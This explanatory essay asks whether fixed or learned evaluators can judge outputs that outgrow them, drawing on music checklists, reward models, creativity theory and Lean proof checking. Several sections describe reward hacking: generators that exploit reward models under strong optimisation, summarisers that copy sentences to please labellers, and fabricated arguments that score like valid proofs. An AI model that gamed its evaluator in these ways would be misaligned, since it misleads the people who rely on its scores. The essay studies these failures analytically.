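# Whether fixed rules can judge outputs that outgrow them, and how learned evaluators fail

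## What does it mean for an output to outgrow its evaluator?

An evaluator is anything that assigns a score or verdict to an output, such as a mark scheme, a competition jury, a suite of software tests, or a neural network that grades a chatbot's answers. A generator is whatever produces the outputs, which may be a person, a search program or a trained model. The makers of an evaluator decide what counts as good with some range of outputs in mind. As generators change, their outputs may eventually outgrow the evaluator, meaning that its verdicts on them are missing, wrong or no longer informative. Programmers of computer music have worked with automatic evaluators since at least the 1990s, and companies that train language models against automatic scores now face this problem too.

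A small invented example helps to tell the possible failures apart. A program writes short melodies, and a checklist gives one point for each of five items:

1. every note belongs to the scale of C major (the white keys of a piano);
2. the last note is C;
3. no jump between neighbouring notes is wider than an octave;
4. no note sounds more than three times in a row;
5. the melody uses at least five different notes.

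The list is crude but reasonable. A random string of notes will usually lose the first two points, while C E G A G E D C, a passable tune, earns all five. Real programs have relied on evaluators not much longer. In *Induction and Recapitulation of Deep Musical Structure*, Spector and Alpern evolved programs that answered a four-bar jazz phrase with four bars of their own. They scored the answers on five criteria, including rhythmic coherence and a balance of tonal novelty. *Evolutionary Music Tutorial* (Biles, 2004) describes programs that write four-part harmony and score it by counting broken rules.

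Suppose that a panel of listeners also hears the melodies. The checklist can go wrong in four ways.

| Melody | Checklist score | Listeners | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tone that slides from C up to the next C and back | none | intrigued | no verdict |
| G G G G B♭ G F E♭ C B♭ (a blues phrase) | 2 | like it | good work rejected |
| C D E F G F E D C D E F G F E D C (a scale exercise) | 5 | bored | bad work accepted |
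| C E G A G E D C, and E D C D E G A C | 5 and 5 | much prefer the second | saturation |

The sliding tone has no separate notes, so rules about notes do not apply to it. Software seldom records that a rule did not apply. It may stop with an error, or it may treat "no violation found" as a pass, which is easily mistaken for a real verdict. With a pass on every rule, the sliding tone gets three points, one more than the blues phrase, for avoiding jumps, repeats and wrong notes that it could not have contained.

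The blues phrase loses points for its flattened notes, open ending and hammered G, which are much of what makes it a blues phrase. Whoever wrote the checklist was thinking of nursery tunes. A composer who gave up keys altogether would go further and change the rules that define the style, which some researchers call transformational creativity. The checklist fails in the opposite way on the scale exercise, which is boring but breaks no rule, because nothing on the list measures boredom.

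Saturation is a different failure, because every verdict can be correct. Both tunes in the last row deserve to pass. But if the program improves until everything it writes earns a 5, we can no longer use the score to tell which melody is better or whether next month's version is an improvement. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace a more general form of the problem to compression, in which an evaluator reduces many features of an output to one number, so quite different outputs can get the same score. Their example is a flawed evaluator that gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

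Written rules can still be useful. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a network trained to predict the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered and repeated themselves. After they trained it further with rewards for following rules of music theory, listeners rated its melodies as significantly more pleasing. Biles reports that harmony programs do well when someone supplies the chords, but have more difficulty when they must also invent them. That difficulty may come as much from having more possibilities to search as from any flaw in how the rules judge the results.

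### Fixed, learned and adaptive evaluators

The checklist is a fixed evaluator because its rules stay the same while the generator changes. If its author kept revising it as the outputs changed, for example by permitting E♭ and B♭ after hearing the blues phrase, it would be an adaptive evaluator. A learned evaluator is built from examples of judgements instead of written rules. For example, someone might collect listeners' opinions on a few thousand melodies and train a neural network to match them as closely as possible. An evaluator can also combine rules and learning. *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* (2017) describes RL-Tuner, another melody system by Jaques and colleagues, whose reward was partly handcrafted from music theory and partly learned from existing tunes.

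A learned evaluator can also be fixed. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Once training stops and the weights no longer change, the network gives the same melody the same score every time, as the checklist does. The weights amount to a very long arithmetical rule that nobody wrote down and nobody can read item by item. Anyone can see that the blues phrase lost its points on items 1, 2 and 4, whereas a network's low score comes with no reasons. The network also returns a number for every input it can process, so it would score the sliding tone even if no example in its training data had any bearing on sliding tones.

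Developers of language models accept these drawbacks because they often cannot write suitable rules. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that most language tasks lack the rule-based signals available in mathematics and coding, and that nobody has a ready formula for helpfulness or the quality of a summary. People can still tell which of two summaries is better, and the usual method starts from such judgements.

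### How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model is a network that learns from human or AI preferences to score outputs. Its scores are then used to train a generator. When the preferences come from humans, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A learned evaluator is trained on comparisons. The generator writes two melodies, or two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to an early language model, showing labellers four texts at a time to save reading. The researchers asked for choices because people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores, but choices are noisy too. On two of the tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the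 hired labellers 38% of the time on one of these tasks and 46% on the other.

The next step turns the choices into scores. Developers typically take a language model and give it a new final layer that outputs a single number, r. They then assume, following what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

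P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the network gives melody A a score of 1.5 and melody B a score of 0.5, the formula gives about a 73% chance that a listener prefers A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the listener's actual choice, which is about 0.31 if the listener chose A and 1.31 if the listener chose B. Over many pairs, training adjusts the weights until the total penalty is small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

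Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 1.5 therefore means only that the network predicts people will prefer that melody to one with a lower score, not that the melody is good.

The reward model can now judge outputs in place of the listeners. The generator writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the generator's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Ziegler and colleagues did this with two million trial outputs, far more than they could have shown to people. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the generator's weights.

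In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score as the generator drifts from its starting point. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they compare how probable each of the new generator's outputs is now with how probable it was at the start, and average the natural logarithms of those ratios. An unchanged generator has a KL divergence of zero. One that has dropped half of its repertoire and writes everything in the remaining half twice as often has a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n sampling, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.4 nats for picking the best of ten outputs and about 5.9 for the best of a thousand. The measure works best for comparing runs of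 one method, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimisation.

One reason Ziegler and colleagues give for the penalty is that it keeps the generator from moving too far from the range in which the reward model is valid. Jaques and colleagues had used the same penalty with their music rules, partly because, they wrote, hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". Ziegler and colleagues also tried an adaptive evaluator. They kept collecting judgements of the generator's latest outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

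### When the measure becomes the target

The proxy score is the number that training pushes up. To learn whether quality has risen with it, developers need a reference score from a judge that they trust more and that isn't used in the optimisation. Many papers call this reference "gold", which overstates its reliability. Gao and colleagues' gold standard was itself a large reward model, because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much.

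Human judges also take shortcuts. After training on 60,000 comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, though not to the first three sentences of the article. The researchers suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. They also called it "perilous" to test a model on the same pool of labellers who had trained it, because their approval would show only that the model had learned to please that pool.

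The general worry is known as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it a year later. People now usually quote it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

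Goodhart's law is loose, and how much harm follows from relying on a measure depends on the measure's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers the simplest case, in which the measure equals the true goal plus a random error. Choosing the highest scores then partly means choosing errors that happen to raise the score. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in quality is a constant fraction of the gain in score. That fraction is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, two extra points of score bring an expected one point of quality. The score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. The outcome can be much worse if very large errors are more common than very large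 differences in quality, because a higher score among the top scorers can then go with lower quality.

Gao and colleagues did see the reference score rise and then fall as they optimised the proxy, so either the errors in their experiments were of a more harmful kind or something other than noise caused the fall. One possible cause is that strong optimisation produces atypical outputs, for which the measure no longer tracks the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this problem, drawing on a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in learned evaluators, where strong optimisation drives the generator towards kinds of output that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, and superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score.

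### Two separate questions

Whether an evaluator can judge an output correctly at all is a separate question from whether its judgments stay correct when someone selects outputs for scoring well. The evaluator can't judge the blues phrase correctly because nothing in the five items separates good blues from bad. This would be true even if the program had written the phrase by accident and nobody had ever tried to raise a score.

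An evaluator that is accurate on ordinary outputs can still be wrong about many of the outputs it scores highest. Suppose the program writes 1,000 melodies. Ten are good tunes that score 5, ten are scale exercises that also score 5, and the checklist correctly gives the other 980 lower scores. It is wrong about only 1% of the melodies, but if we keep only those that scored 5, half are scale exercises. If the program then trains on its own top scorers, it may well drift towards scale exercises, because they are easier to write than good tunes. The share of errors among the top scorers can climb towards 100% even if the checklist and the score it gives each melody stay the same.

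Fixing one problem may not fix the other. Adding E♭ and B♭ to the permitted notes makes the blues phrase's score fairer but doesn't correct the scores of the scale exercises. A penalty on KL divergence keeps the program close to its ordinary melodies, which the checklist mostly scores correctly, but the blues phrase would still score badly, and a strong enough penalty could keep the program from ever writing it.

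## Why do some creativity researchers say fixed standards cannot judge transformational work?

The blues phrase lost points on the checklist because the checklist's author had another kind of melody in mind. Some researchers in computational creativity, the field that studies programs for making art, music, jokes or theories, suspect that every fixed standard has the same weakness. They argue that a fixed standard may judge familiar kinds of work well, but not work that changes what its kind includes.

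These researchers take much of their vocabulary from Margaret Boden. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*, she defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. She describes three types. The first combines familiar ideas in a new way, such as comparing an atom to the solar system. The other two involve conceptual spaces, which are structured styles of thought that a group shares, such as the sonnet, the fugue or a theory in chemistry. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within a space, as a street artist does when drawing new portraits every day. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before.

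Boden thinks it is fairly easy to make a program transform a space. Evolutionary art programs change their own rules at random and often produce images that look unrelated to the previous generation. The hard part is choosing which images to keep. A person usually does this, because nobody can state aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to apply them. Those values also differ between cultures and change over time. A transformed style can be so shocking that even fellow artists or scientists struggle to see any value in it. Boden makes an exception for science, where people can often state the criteria clearly enough to automate them. Biochemists use such programs to design new drug molecules.

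### Rules of style and rules of value

Critics complained that Boden's account was short on detail. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, restated it in the notation of sets. His framework has four main parts:

- U, the universe, contains every possible concept, finished or unfinished.
- R, a set of rules, picks out the members of U that belong to the conceptual space.
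- T, another set of rules, describes how a particular creator gets from one concept to the next.
- E, a third set of rules, determines which concepts have value.

Boden had not separated R, the rules of a style, from T, a creator's technique for working within them. An expert organist and a beginning student may both know the rules of a Bach chorale, so they share R, but only the organist can harmonise a tune in that style at first sight, because they differ in T. A creator using a given technique may also be unable to reach some concepts that the rules allow. If the creator learns a new technique and finds one of these concepts, it may look like a breakthrough to everyone else, even though the rules have stayed the same.

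Technique can also lead a creator out of the space. Wiggins calls this aberration, a negative word he chose because people in the arts are often hostile to changes of style. Let B be the set of concepts that a creator reaches by T but R excludes. Wiggins applies E to the members of B and distinguishes three outcomes.

| Aberration | Members of B that E values | Response Wiggins suggests |
|---|---|---|
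| Perfect | all | widen R to admit them |
| Productive | some | widen R to admit the valued ones, and change T to stop producing the rest |
| Pointless | none | keep R and change T |

Suppose a program that writes melodies in C major strays from the key four times, and a listening panel likes only one of the results, a blues phrase. The rule about keys is part of R, and the panel's opinions can serve as E. The aberration is productive, so the remedy is to loosen the rule about keys and make the program less likely to write anything like the other three.

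The checklist could not have led to this remedy. Its first two items, about the scale and the last note, are rules of style used to measure value. They put part of R into E, so the blues phrase doesn't show that a fixed E must fail outside the old space.

Wiggins defines E, the rules for evaluating concepts, over the whole of U, the universe of possible concepts, and not only over the conceptual space. He has to, since E could not otherwise sort aberrations, which fall outside that space. He also suggests that a transformation would normally have to be valuable by the criteria that governed the original space. He leaves for later work whether new ideas might change E.

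### Two arguments for standards that change

*Digits that are not* (Kazakçı, Cherti and Kégl, 2016) expresses more doubt about a fixed standard of evaluation (E). Evolutionary programs usually rely on a fitness function, a score that decides which candidates survive. The designer either writes the score in advance or asks a person to judge each candidate. In both cases the standard comes from outside the program, which can't develop its own for the new things it makes. The researchers call this the fitness function barrier.

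These researchers also describe a tension between novelty and value. People may have trouble judging the value of an object that is very different from everything before it, and an object they can judge easily may not be very new. One of their examples is the first smartphone. Reviewers criticised it for lacking a stylus, applying a standard that made sense for earlier devices.

The researchers wanted to see whether a program could find new types of object without a fitness function. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that reduces an image to a simpler code and then rebuilds the image from the code, on 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They then gave the trained network random noise and repeatedly fed the rebuilt image back in until it stopped changing. Most of the resulting symbols were not recognisable digits, though they had familiar-looking strokes and joins. When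 the researchers grouped the images automatically by similarity, they found coherent families of symbols that could pass for the digits of an imaginary culture. They also tried making random changes to the pixels of existing digits, which quickly produced noise, and to the network's codes, which gave cleaner and more coherent shapes.

The experiment also gives some evidence that a fixed standard can accept new kinds of output. The network's weights stayed the same while it generated symbols, and it settled only on images that it could rebuild without error. It was trained on only ten types of digit, but symbols that belonged to none of them passed this test. However, the test couldn't rank the new symbols, and no panel judged whether some were better than others. Kazakçı and colleagues concede that they have not fully addressed how a program could build its own value function.

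A related proposal came from Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, who wanted to answer the sceptic who says that a creative program only expresses its programmer's creativity. He proposes that a system has creative autonomy if it meets three criteria:

1. It can evaluate a creation without asking anyone else for an opinion at the time.
2. It starts and guides changes to its own standards, without anyone telling it when or how to make them.
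3. Neither its evaluations nor its changes of standard are purely random.

A fixed evaluator can meet the first and third criteria but not the second. Jennings imagines a program that starts with no preferences and learns what various critics like. It also stores its greatest successes and must keep their average rating from falling sharply. Suppose a critic who once praised a piece now attacks a very similar one. The program must record the critic's new opinion accurately, which lowers its rating of the old piece. To keep the average from falling too far, it adds a standard of its own that still rates the old piece as good. Jennings thinks that if there were only one critic, that critic could manipulate these changes. He expects many critics with different tastes to make manipulation much harder, but he presents this as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

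The proposal is about who deserves credit for a work, and a system can earn that credit without judging well. The three criteria don't require the new standards to be better than the old ones. Jennings's imaginary program revises its standards to protect its rating of its own work, which would not make it a good judge. Conversely, a fixed evaluator might judge a new style correctly and still lack creative autonomy.

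### The missing premise

These authors do not set out a formal proof that fixed standards must fail, but their concerns suggest an argument along these lines:

1. Transformational work breaks rules that defined the conceptual space before it.
2. A fixed evaluator uses only standards that its makers settled before the rules changed.
3. Therefore, a fixed evaluator cannot tell good transformational work from bad.

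The conclusion does not follow from the two premises. Both could be true in Wiggins's framework, where the rules that define the conceptual space (R) change while the rules for evaluation (E) stay fixed, and E could still judge the new work correctly. The conclusion would follow if we added the premise that what counts as good depends on the kind of artefact, so standards settled for one kind do not carry over to another.

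Jennings gives an example that partly supports it. Someone may know in detail how a critic judges chairs but nothing about how the same critic judges tables. Applying the chair standards to a table makes little sense. Jennings's program would instead use its information about critics in general and attach a level of confidence to the result. So some standards belong to chairs, while others, such as stability, apply to almost any furniture. The smartphone reviewers had a similar choice. They could ask whether a phone had a stylus, a standard tied to the older devices, or whether people could use it easily, which applied to the new devices too.

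How far the argument holds therefore depends on how general the evaluator's standards are. An evaluator with standards only for chairs will have trouble judging tables, just as the checklist had trouble judging blues. The argument shows that every fixed evaluator fails only if the added premise holds for every standard that an evaluator's makers could have written.

### Benzene as a counterexample

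Boden's best-known example of transformational creativity is the structure of benzene. Chemists had thought of such carbon compounds as open chains, some of them branched. In the 1860s Friedrich August Kekulé proposed that benzene's six carbon atoms form a closed ring. His proposal changed the rules for what a molecule could look like, but as Wiggins points out, the standard for judging a proposed structure did not depend on its shape. Chemists judged it by whether it explained the chemical data, and by that existing standard the ring did better than earlier proposals.

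One way to make such a comparison is to count isomers, which are compounds made of the same atoms in different arrangements. Chemists find one product when they replace one of benzene's hydrogen atoms with a chlorine atom, and three when they replace two. Anyone can work out on paper how many products a proposed structure would allow.

| Structure | Products with one chlorine | Products with two chlorines |
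|---|---|---|
| Six carbons in a row, each with one hydrogen | 3 | 9 |
| Ring with fixed, alternating single and double bonds | 1 | 4 |
| Ring with six identical bonds | 1 | 3 |
| What chemists find | 1 | 3 |

The row is a simplified chain that illustrates the method. One chlorine can go at the end, next to the end, or near the middle, which gives three products. Two chlorines can occupy 15 pairs of positions, or nine if we count an arrangement and its reversal as one. On a ring of identical bonds, every position is equivalent, so adding one chlorine gives only one product. Adding two gives three products, because the chlorines can be neighbours, have one carbon between them, or sit opposite each other. If single and double bonds alternate in fixed places, however, neighbours joined by a single bond differ from those joined by a double bond, and the predicted number rises to four.

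The count favours the ring over the chain, and using it requires no rule about rings. It also reveals a flaw in the ring with fixed alternating bonds, and chemists now describe all six bonds as identical. Chemists could therefore use an old standard to tell a better version of the new idea from a worse one, rather than simply accept the ring because it was new.

So the added premise is false if it is meant to cover every standard. A fixed evaluator could still fail on benzene because it has no way to represent the molecule. For example, a program that counts isomers but accepts only open chains could not read benzene's ring, just as the checklist could not be applied to the sliding tone, which had no notes to check. The isomer count would still be a good standard, but the program would need a more general way to represent molecules.

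Researchers also disagree about whether the benzene ring broke a rule. In *Transformation Is All You Need*, a 2026 proposal for multi-agent creativity, Luke and Cronin discard Wiggins's boundary between allowed and disallowed concepts. They instead organise a space by how likely a person is to discover each concept, given what that person has already found. Transformation changes these probabilities, so ideas that once seemed remote become easy to reach. On this account, Kekulé was unlikely to think of the ring because it was too unusual, not because it was invalid.

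If Luke and Cronin are right, the first premise is also false, because transformational work can lie inside the old space. They treat a change in the value function as a different thing, more like accepting ideas one used to reject than noticing ideas one used to miss. A value function could then stay the same through a transformation, although their imagined agents can revise their tastes and share them with one another. The paper offers a framework but no experiments, so its account of discovery still needs testing. It also offers limited reassurance to anyone who uses a learned evaluator, because an idea that people were unlikely to think of is probably scarce in the evaluator's training data too, even if no rule excluded it.

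### When the standards themselves change

Benzene is a favourable case for fixed standards because chemists before and after Kekulé wanted theories that fitted the data. Painters may not share such a common purpose when styles change. If viewers once valued portraits for their likeness to the sitter and later value them for other reasons, an evaluator that measures likeness will not measure what later viewers value.

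In his reply to Boden on the National Humanities Center page, the computer scientist Alan Bundy suggested one way to look for more lasting standards. He compares a conceptual space to the rules of rugby. Players explore the space when they find new tactics within the rules, and the sport's governing board transforms it when it changes the rules. The board chooses rules with the aim of making the game attractive to watch and reasonably safe to play. Bundy calls this higher level a meta-space. A count of injuries could help judge a new scrum rule even if nobody had thought of the rule when the counting began.

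Bundy points out that a person has usually built a computer's meta-space in advance, and so has already done the hard part. The higher standards may also change. For example, a governing board might decide that it had cared too much about spectators and too little about players' long-term health. A more general standard can make an evaluator last longer, but there may be no final standard that every later generation accepts.

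If an audience's taste changes, an evaluator that once matched it perfectly will reject work that people now admire. Whether this is a mistake depends on whose opinion the evaluator was supposed to measure, so someone has to choose that before we can call its scores wrong. Wiggins notes that some creators may adopt a new R (the rules that define a kind of work) while others don't, and he thinks this can reasonably happen only if they have different versions of E (the rules for judging it). Tonal harmony, for example, remained common long after modernist composers had abandoned it. A fixed evaluator of tonal music could be right about what one group of listeners likes and wrong about another.

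A weaker version of the argument seems reasonable. Fixed evaluators will misjudge transformational work when the standards people want applied change along with the kind of artefact, and the evaluators lack a more general standard that covers the change. This is probably common in the arts. It may also happen in science, but fitting the data is a more durable standard than most.

### Misleading a search is different from misjudging the result

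Evolutionary computation offers another argument against fixed objectives. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that an objective can misdirect a search for the thing it describes. In their best-known experiments, a program evolved neural networks to drive a robot through a maze. In the ordinary version, the networks that brought the robot closest to the goal were the most likely to produce the next generation. In a hard maze, this led robots into a dead end just below the goal. To reach the goal, they first had to move away from it, which the score discouraged.

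Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, rewards behaviour that differs from what earlier robots have done. In the maze, this meant reaching places no robot had yet explored. Repeated visits to the dead end stopped earning rewards, so the program tried other paths and became more likely to find the way out. Lehman and Stanley report that novelty search significantly outperformed search for the objective, both in the maze and in a task where a two-legged body learned to walk. Their paper *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, published in *Genetic Programming Theory and Practice*, suggests that more ambitious objectives tend to give a search less useful guidance along the way.

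These results do not show that the objective judges finished work badly. Suppose robot A stops in the dead end, one metre from the goal, while robot B stops ten metres away on a path that leads there. Ranking them by distance to the goal puts A ahead, which is misleading if we want to know which robot to develop further. But once a robot has reached the goal, its distance is zero, which correctly indicates success. Novelty search ignores the goal when choosing which robots to develop, but still checks whether one has reached it so that the search can stop.

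Steering a search and judging its results are easy to confuse because one score often does both. A reward model's score, for instance, steers the generator and may also be reported as a measure of progress. Kazakçı and colleagues complain that a fixed fitness function determines the kind of value a program can seek, which is mainly a concern about steering. It is a good reason to search in other ways, but people might still use a fixed test to choose among the results.

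Novelty search also has a fixed component, since someone has to decide what counts as a difference in behaviour. Comparing robots by where they end up makes sense in a maze, but comparing them by the number of turns they make might produce many new ways to spin in circles. For melodies or paintings, deciding which differences are interesting may be nearly as hard as deciding which works are good.

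### Fixed criteria for unusual work

If fixed criteria could identify good work that breaks with its genre, that would be more direct evidence against the strong argument. In *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, Ritchie (2007) proposed formulas for a related purpose, judging whether a program had behaved creatively from its outputs alone. Each output receives two ratings between 0 and 1, one for typicality (how far it is an example of the intended kind, such as a poem) and one for quality. Ritchie also compares the outputs with the inspiring set, the existing examples that guided the program's construction.

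He combines these ingredients into 18 criteria. Some reward a program for producing recognisable poems at all, which is already an achievement for some programs. Others look for good work that is untypical. Criterion 7, for instance, is

number of outputs that are good and untypical / number of outputs that are untypical

A program that wrote ten untypical poems, four of them good, would score 0.4. A poem doesn't lose points for breaking the conventions of its genre. Ritchie notes that such criteria might correspond to Boden's transformational creativity, although he deliberately says nothing about whether the program changed any rules internally.

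Ritchie describes how Pablo Gervás applied the criteria to WASP, his program for writing Spanish verse. Volunteers rated 168 short stanzas, and Gervás tried different thresholds for calling a stanza typical or good. With the same stanzas and ratings, criterion 7 gave 0.12 when both thresholds were 0.7, 0.45 when only the quality threshold was lowered to 0.3, and zero when both were 0.5. Ritchie suggests setting thresholds by comparison with human work, but he presents his criteria as a repertoire to choose from, not a settled standard.

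An even larger part of the judgement lies outside the formulas, because Ritchie expects people to supply the ratings. Their opinions can change after they encounter a new style, so the evaluator as a whole may change even though the formulas stay fixed. Some researchers have replaced the human judges with calculations. For Divago, a program that blends concepts such as horse and bird, they measured quality by how well an output met a goal specified beforehand. The whole evaluator then stays fixed, but Ritchie observes that this also changes the task, because the program now aims at a target that an algorithm can recognise instead of a hazy notion of a good artefact.

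Lamb and colleagues (2018), in a survey for *ACM Computing Surveys*, questioned the reliability and validity of many proposed methods for evaluating creativity. One response is to define creativity independently of cultural appropriateness and perceived value, as Dorin and Korb (2009) do in *Improbable Creativity*. Under such a definition, changes in taste need not affect whether a work is creative, but they would still affect whether people think it is good, which is what an evaluator of melodies or proofs usually has to decide.

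### A yes-or-no test based on shorter descriptions

More ambitiously, Nomura (2026) suggests in *Creative Integration* that an idea is a creative integration if it resolves a genuine conflict and makes the whole situation shorter to describe. He conjectures that all real creativity is of this kind, but leaves the question open. His criterion doesn't mention music, painting or any other field, so a change in the rules of one field should not make it obsolete.

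Nomura's main example is James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Before it, physicists needed five or six separate laws for electricity and magnetism, along with special treatment for awkward cases and separate solutions for different arrangements. Maxwell's theory covered both subjects with four connected equations. To estimate how much simpler the description became, Nomura counts the principles, parameters, exceptions and boundaries between accounts before and after the change, using the same descriptive language both times.

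A candidate must also pass four tests:

1. The conflict is real and would not disappear if someone supplied a missing ingredient.
2. The two sides compete, so that people cannot simply have both.
3. A newly discovered principle shortens the description.
4. The saving comes from removing the conflict itself.

Nomura says reinforcement learning from human feedback fails the first test. The agent lacked a reward signal, and training a reward model supplied one, so there was no conflict to resolve. He calls the criterion decidable because it is meant to give a definite verdict on each case, with doubtful cases sent for review. Whether a fixed procedure can always give the right verdict is a separate question in the theory of computation.

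The evidence is promising in places, but it comes largely from Nomura, who made the proposal. Nomura assembled 201 cases from 61 fields, with 52 labelled as creative integrations and 149 as something else. One curator supplied most of the judgements, and the full collection has not been released. When a language model applied the four tests without seeing the labels, it accepted 86.5% of the creative integrations and rejected 98.6% of the others. In a check of 15 cases, a separate count of description lengths matched the verdicts in all 15, and a second family of models matched them in 14.

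Rewording the cases caused more trouble. Nomura had another agent describe 50 cases in different words and then repeated the count. He had decided in advance that at least 90% of the verdicts should stay the same, but only 85% did. Another test gave the model only a name and a situation and let it frame the conflict itself. It accepted all 29 genuine integrations but correctly rejected only 70% of the other cases. Nomura attributes the errors to overly generous framings, and he proposes stricter rules for using the original description and a requirement that two judges agree.

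His own discussion of complex numbers shows why framing matters. If we say that mathematicians needed a solution to x² + 1 = 0 and added the number i to provide one, the work fails the criterion because it counts as supplying a missing ingredient. If we say instead that the complex plane brought algebra and geometry together, the work passes. The mathematics and the four tests are the same in both cases, but someone has chosen a different conflict to test.

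## Is there a limit in principle to what a fixed rule can judge?

The benzene case suggests that an old standard can judge a new idea if the standard is general enough and the evaluator can represent the idea. Proof checkers meet both conditions better than almost any other fixed evaluator. A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical proof written in a formal language and either accepts it or reports an error. Lean, one such program, began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software, and mathematicians later adopted it.

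The simplest proof checkers work line by line. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a few permitted rules, such as the rule that leads from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". The checker compares each line with the rules and needs no information about the proof's overall strategy. Lean's language is more elaborate, but a small part of its code, the kernel, also checks every step against fixed rules. A mathematician may invent a new strategy, but to write it in Lean she has to break it into steps of the permitted kinds, so the kernel can check the resulting proof without any change to its rules.

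The proofs can be far too long for people to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a mistake in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

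### Checked and unchecked proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, about 372 mathematical problems, but only some of the proofs went through a checker. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, 290 of the results came with Lean code. The three manuscripts that OpenAI later withdrew had none. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew them because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

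Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with noticing the problem, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found it in an internal audit and also corrected 14 other papers.

The withdrawals are weak statistical evidence for Lean. They came from one error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single error would probably have been in one of those even if Lean made no difference. A better reason to trust the checked proofs is that a wrong sign in a formal proof normally leaves a step that doesn't follow, which Lean's kernel rejects but a tired reader may miss. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. Infobae reports that he expects some errors, possibly serious ones, in the unchecked majority.

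Lean checks only whether a proof is valid. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A checker passes obscure and illuminating proofs alike, so it is a saturated evaluator for anyone who cares about the difference.

### Is it the theorem people meant?

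The kernel can verify that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but not that the statement is the one the mathematicians had in mind, because their intention isn't in the code.

Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If someone states this in Lean for all natural numbers, the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept it as well formed. This particular mistake does little harm, since nobody will be able to prove the false statement.

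A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to prove that every melody from a program ends on C, but accidentally defines "melody" so that nothing counts as one. The formal statement is then true, because there are no melodies to violate it, and the kernel will accept a very short proof.

Lean code may also prove less than readers assume. Xena found that for about 38 of OpenAI's 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Readers also need to check that the code adds no axioms of its own and doesn't use Lean's "sorry" keyword, which stands in for a missing proof.

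Checking the statement usually takes much less work than checking the proof, but it can still take a lot. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main library. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The author thinks the best evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition might well have made the theorem false.

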